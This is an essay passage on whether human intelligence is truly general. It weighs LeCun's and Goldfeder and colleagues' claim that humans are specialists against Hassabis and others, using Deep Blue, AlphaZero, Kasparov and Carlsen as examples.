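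AlphaZero's training method was more general than any network it trained, and a person's ability to learn is likewise more general than what the person has learned. A person's knowledge of chess openings is about as useless for shogi as AlphaZero's chess network was, but the person can still learn shogi. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game and an engineer to program the rules, whereas a person can keep both games in one brain and start learning the new one without an engineer.

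Some learned skills are useful in almost every domain. Someone who has learned to read can study a driving manual, a recipe or the rules of shogi. This agrees with the theory of identical elements, because many tasks include reading. Chess lessons and memory exercises may do little for a child's other abilities because they share few elements with other tasks. The children in these studies had also spent years learning from everything else in their lives, and a course of lessons adds little to that.

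Chess ability is correlated with other cognitive abilities, though chess lessons don't seem to produce them. Sala and Gobet found that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. They think this is mainly because able people are more likely to take up the game and do well at it. This supports Chollet's view that chess skill is evidence of wider abilities in a person.

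The experiments are therefore consistent with a wide human ability to learn. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this ability is much narrower than it appears.

### LeCun, Hassabis and what a brain could learn in principle

In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the reply from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

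Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general" because their design would in theory let them learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared them to *Turing machines*, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

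Human intelligence is general in the very weak sense that a patient person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any computer program line by line. By Hsu's estimate of up to 40,000 instructions for each chess position, a person carrying out one instruction a second without sleeping would take about 250,000 years to match one second of Deep Blue's search.

The comparison also doesn't distinguish people from Deep Blue. The machine contained ordinary IBM processors, which could have run any program that fitted in their memory, so by this standard its hardware was general too. Its weakness was that somebody else had to write the program. A Turing machine can run any program it receives, but it can't necessarily find the right program for a new problem. Hassabis spoke of learning, which does involve finding one, and the comparison leaves out how a brain does that.

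Hassabis's other argument is more persuasive. LeCun had said that people are terrible at chess because they can't hold a large tree of moves in memory. Hassabis replied that it was amazing people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This argument is based on what people have learned to do and doesn't depend on unlimited time or paper.

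### Carlsen and the sliver

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors published a longer version of his case, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They separate two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and recognising objects. The second is that humanity as a whole can apparently specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. They argue that both reasons are circular, because people judge what counts as a wide range by what people can do.

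Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. They say that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does.

The example shows that human learning has limits. Carlsen has trained since childhood and will never play as well as Stockfish. But how well someone plays chess is separate from how many other things they can learn. Deep Blue would also be bad at chess by the standards of today's programs, but that doesn't make it any broader or narrower than it was in 1997. Besides, nobody knows what perfect play looks like, so any player, even Stockfish, is only good compared with other players.

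Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis. They write that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

They are right about the sliver, as a small calculation shows. Imagine a panel with 60 on–off switches and a lamp. The switches have 2⁶⁰ possible settings, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and a rule specifies for each setting whether the lamp is on. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store the whole list, which takes one bit per setting. If a brain can store 10¹⁶ bits, which is only a guess, the list is more than 100 times too long. The share of all possible rules that the brain could represent is at most:

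2^(10¹⁶) ÷ 2^(1.2 × 10¹⁸)

That share is too small to write out as a decimal. But a data centre with a thousand times as much storage would have the same problem if someone added four more switches. Every finite system can handle only a negligible share of all possible problems, so the calculation doesn't show that people are more specialised than anything else. The same exchange took place years earlier under a forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which argued that people are far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting a complicated program chosen at random. A reader replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs.

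The patternless rules also make up nearly all of the problems that the no-free-lunch theorems average over, and people rarely want to solve them. If we leave them out, the question is what share of the rest people can learn to handle, and nobody knows how to count these structured problems.

The remark about blind spots is harder to answer, because a list of what humans have learned leaves out everything humans have never thought of trying. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. There may also be important kinds of problem that people can't recognise. We know about some human weaknesses, such as difficulty with Wason's cards and large search trees, because other people or machines exposed them, and these are unlikely to be the only ones.

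### Falcons, whales and submarines

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human intelligence isn't universal and that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of the game. They still think people are much more general than other animals, since humans have built machines that go faster than a peregrine falcon's 240-mile-an-hour dive and deeper than a sperm whale. Evolution gave people no instinct for building such machines, and their ancestors rarely had to build anything more complicated than a spear.

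Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the deep sea to make nearly the opposite point. They write that people can achieve their goals in only a very limited range of places, and would fail almost immediately in the deep sea, the Earth's crust or interstellar space. Like all animals and AI systems, people depend on "a very specific context". People also can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that putting a computer running a language model in a desert without power and calling it stupid would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how well we cope in its environment.

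A person without equipment drowns in the deep sea, but a society with shipyards can send a crew to the bottom and bring it back. Drowning also reflects the limits of the body rather than of thinking, so it is weak evidence about how general human intelligence is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's example of the digits of pi is stronger because finding them is purely a matter of thought, but a person who can write a short program can get them in a moment.

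A falcon dives on its own, but no single person could build an aeroplane from raw materials. Aeroplanes required metalworking, mathematics, engines and a way to write down what earlier builders had learned. Humans had brains much like ours for many thousands of years before they could fly. The whale and falcon argument is therefore evidence more about what people can do with their tools and records than about what one brain can do.

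*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes people with computers, and people in organisations, as closer to general intelligence than individuals are. One reader pointed out that humans can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution had never produced a specialist. The author answered that this took society a very long time and that the ability to build on the past was crucial.

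Culture can't be the whole explanation, however, because each new person still has to learn what earlier people discovered. A falcon couldn't learn aerodynamics from books. A child born to hunter-gatherers 10,000 years ago but raised in a modern city could probably have learned to fly a plane in months or years, rather than over thousands of generations.

Much of culture consists of turning strange problems into ones that suit human abilities. People can't see radio waves, so engineers build instruments that display them as pictures. Pilots can't feel altitude, so they read it from a dial. Another reader of the same post suggested that people can learn a very wide range of skills, but only if the new domain maps easily onto a way of thinking they already have. If so, human generality depends partly on finding good mappings, and people may make no progress on a problem until someone finds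 one.

The distinction between individual and group also applies to Deep Blue. Deep Blue and its engineers together could learn from a defeat, and it would be inconsistent to count Kasparov's teachers and books but ignore IBM's staff. But in both groups, people did the learning. Deep Blue could not have learned anything without its engineers, who did not need it to study something new.

### Speed of learning as a goal

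Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal. They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead, which could learn to do better than humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because testing every possible skill would never end.

How fast a system learns a given task is easier to measure than how general it is, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Suppose one system can learn ten skills in an hour each, and another can learn a thousand skills in two hours each. Most people would prefer the second, even though it learns each skill more slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues count the range of learnable tasks as part of adaptability, so their measure still depends on breadth. They limit that range to tasks with "utility" but don't define the term. They therefore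 face the same problem of arbitrary weights as theorists who measure general intelligence directly.

Their goal is also close to what many people already mean by generality. They say that Chollet's definition is the most similar to theirs, except that he calls it general. Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much a system learns, not how much it knows. The two sides disagree largely about whether a wide but limited ability to learn should be called "general".

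They do disagree about how to build AI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that with limited resources, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that does nothing else. Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict protein shapes. They add that training on several tasks can make a system worse at each if the tasks compete for the same capacity, but can also help if the tasks have something in common. They underestimate this benefit. The leading models in 2026 are strong at both mathematics and software engineering, which have a good deal in common.

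GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a measure based on speed would not always favour people either. How fast people learn also depends on what they already know, which is why players struggled with a simple video game when Dubey and colleagues hid its familiar visual cues.

### Kasparov as a specialist

If LeCun is right, the 1997 match was between two specialists, which weakens the usual contrast between human and machine. Kasparov's chess skill was itself narrow, since it consisted largely of patterns that were no more useful outside chess than Deep Blue's circuits. He would have lost much of his advantage over ordinary players in remembering a board if the pieces had been placed at random. And no one can say that his intelligence would have worked on most mathematically possible problems.

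Even if human intelligence is more general than Deep Blue's only by degree, that difference can still be very large. Evolution adapted people to a changing world of tools, plants, animals and other people with their own plans, while Deep Blue's engineers built it only to play chess.

The larger difference is that Kasparov could learn new subjects, while Deep Blue had no way to learn even a second board game. Kasparov learned his chess patterns with the same brain that had learned Russian, and after he retired from professional chess in 2005, he went into politics and writing. Judging by the experiments on transfer, chess probably gave him little direct help with either, and he had to learn them more or less separately.
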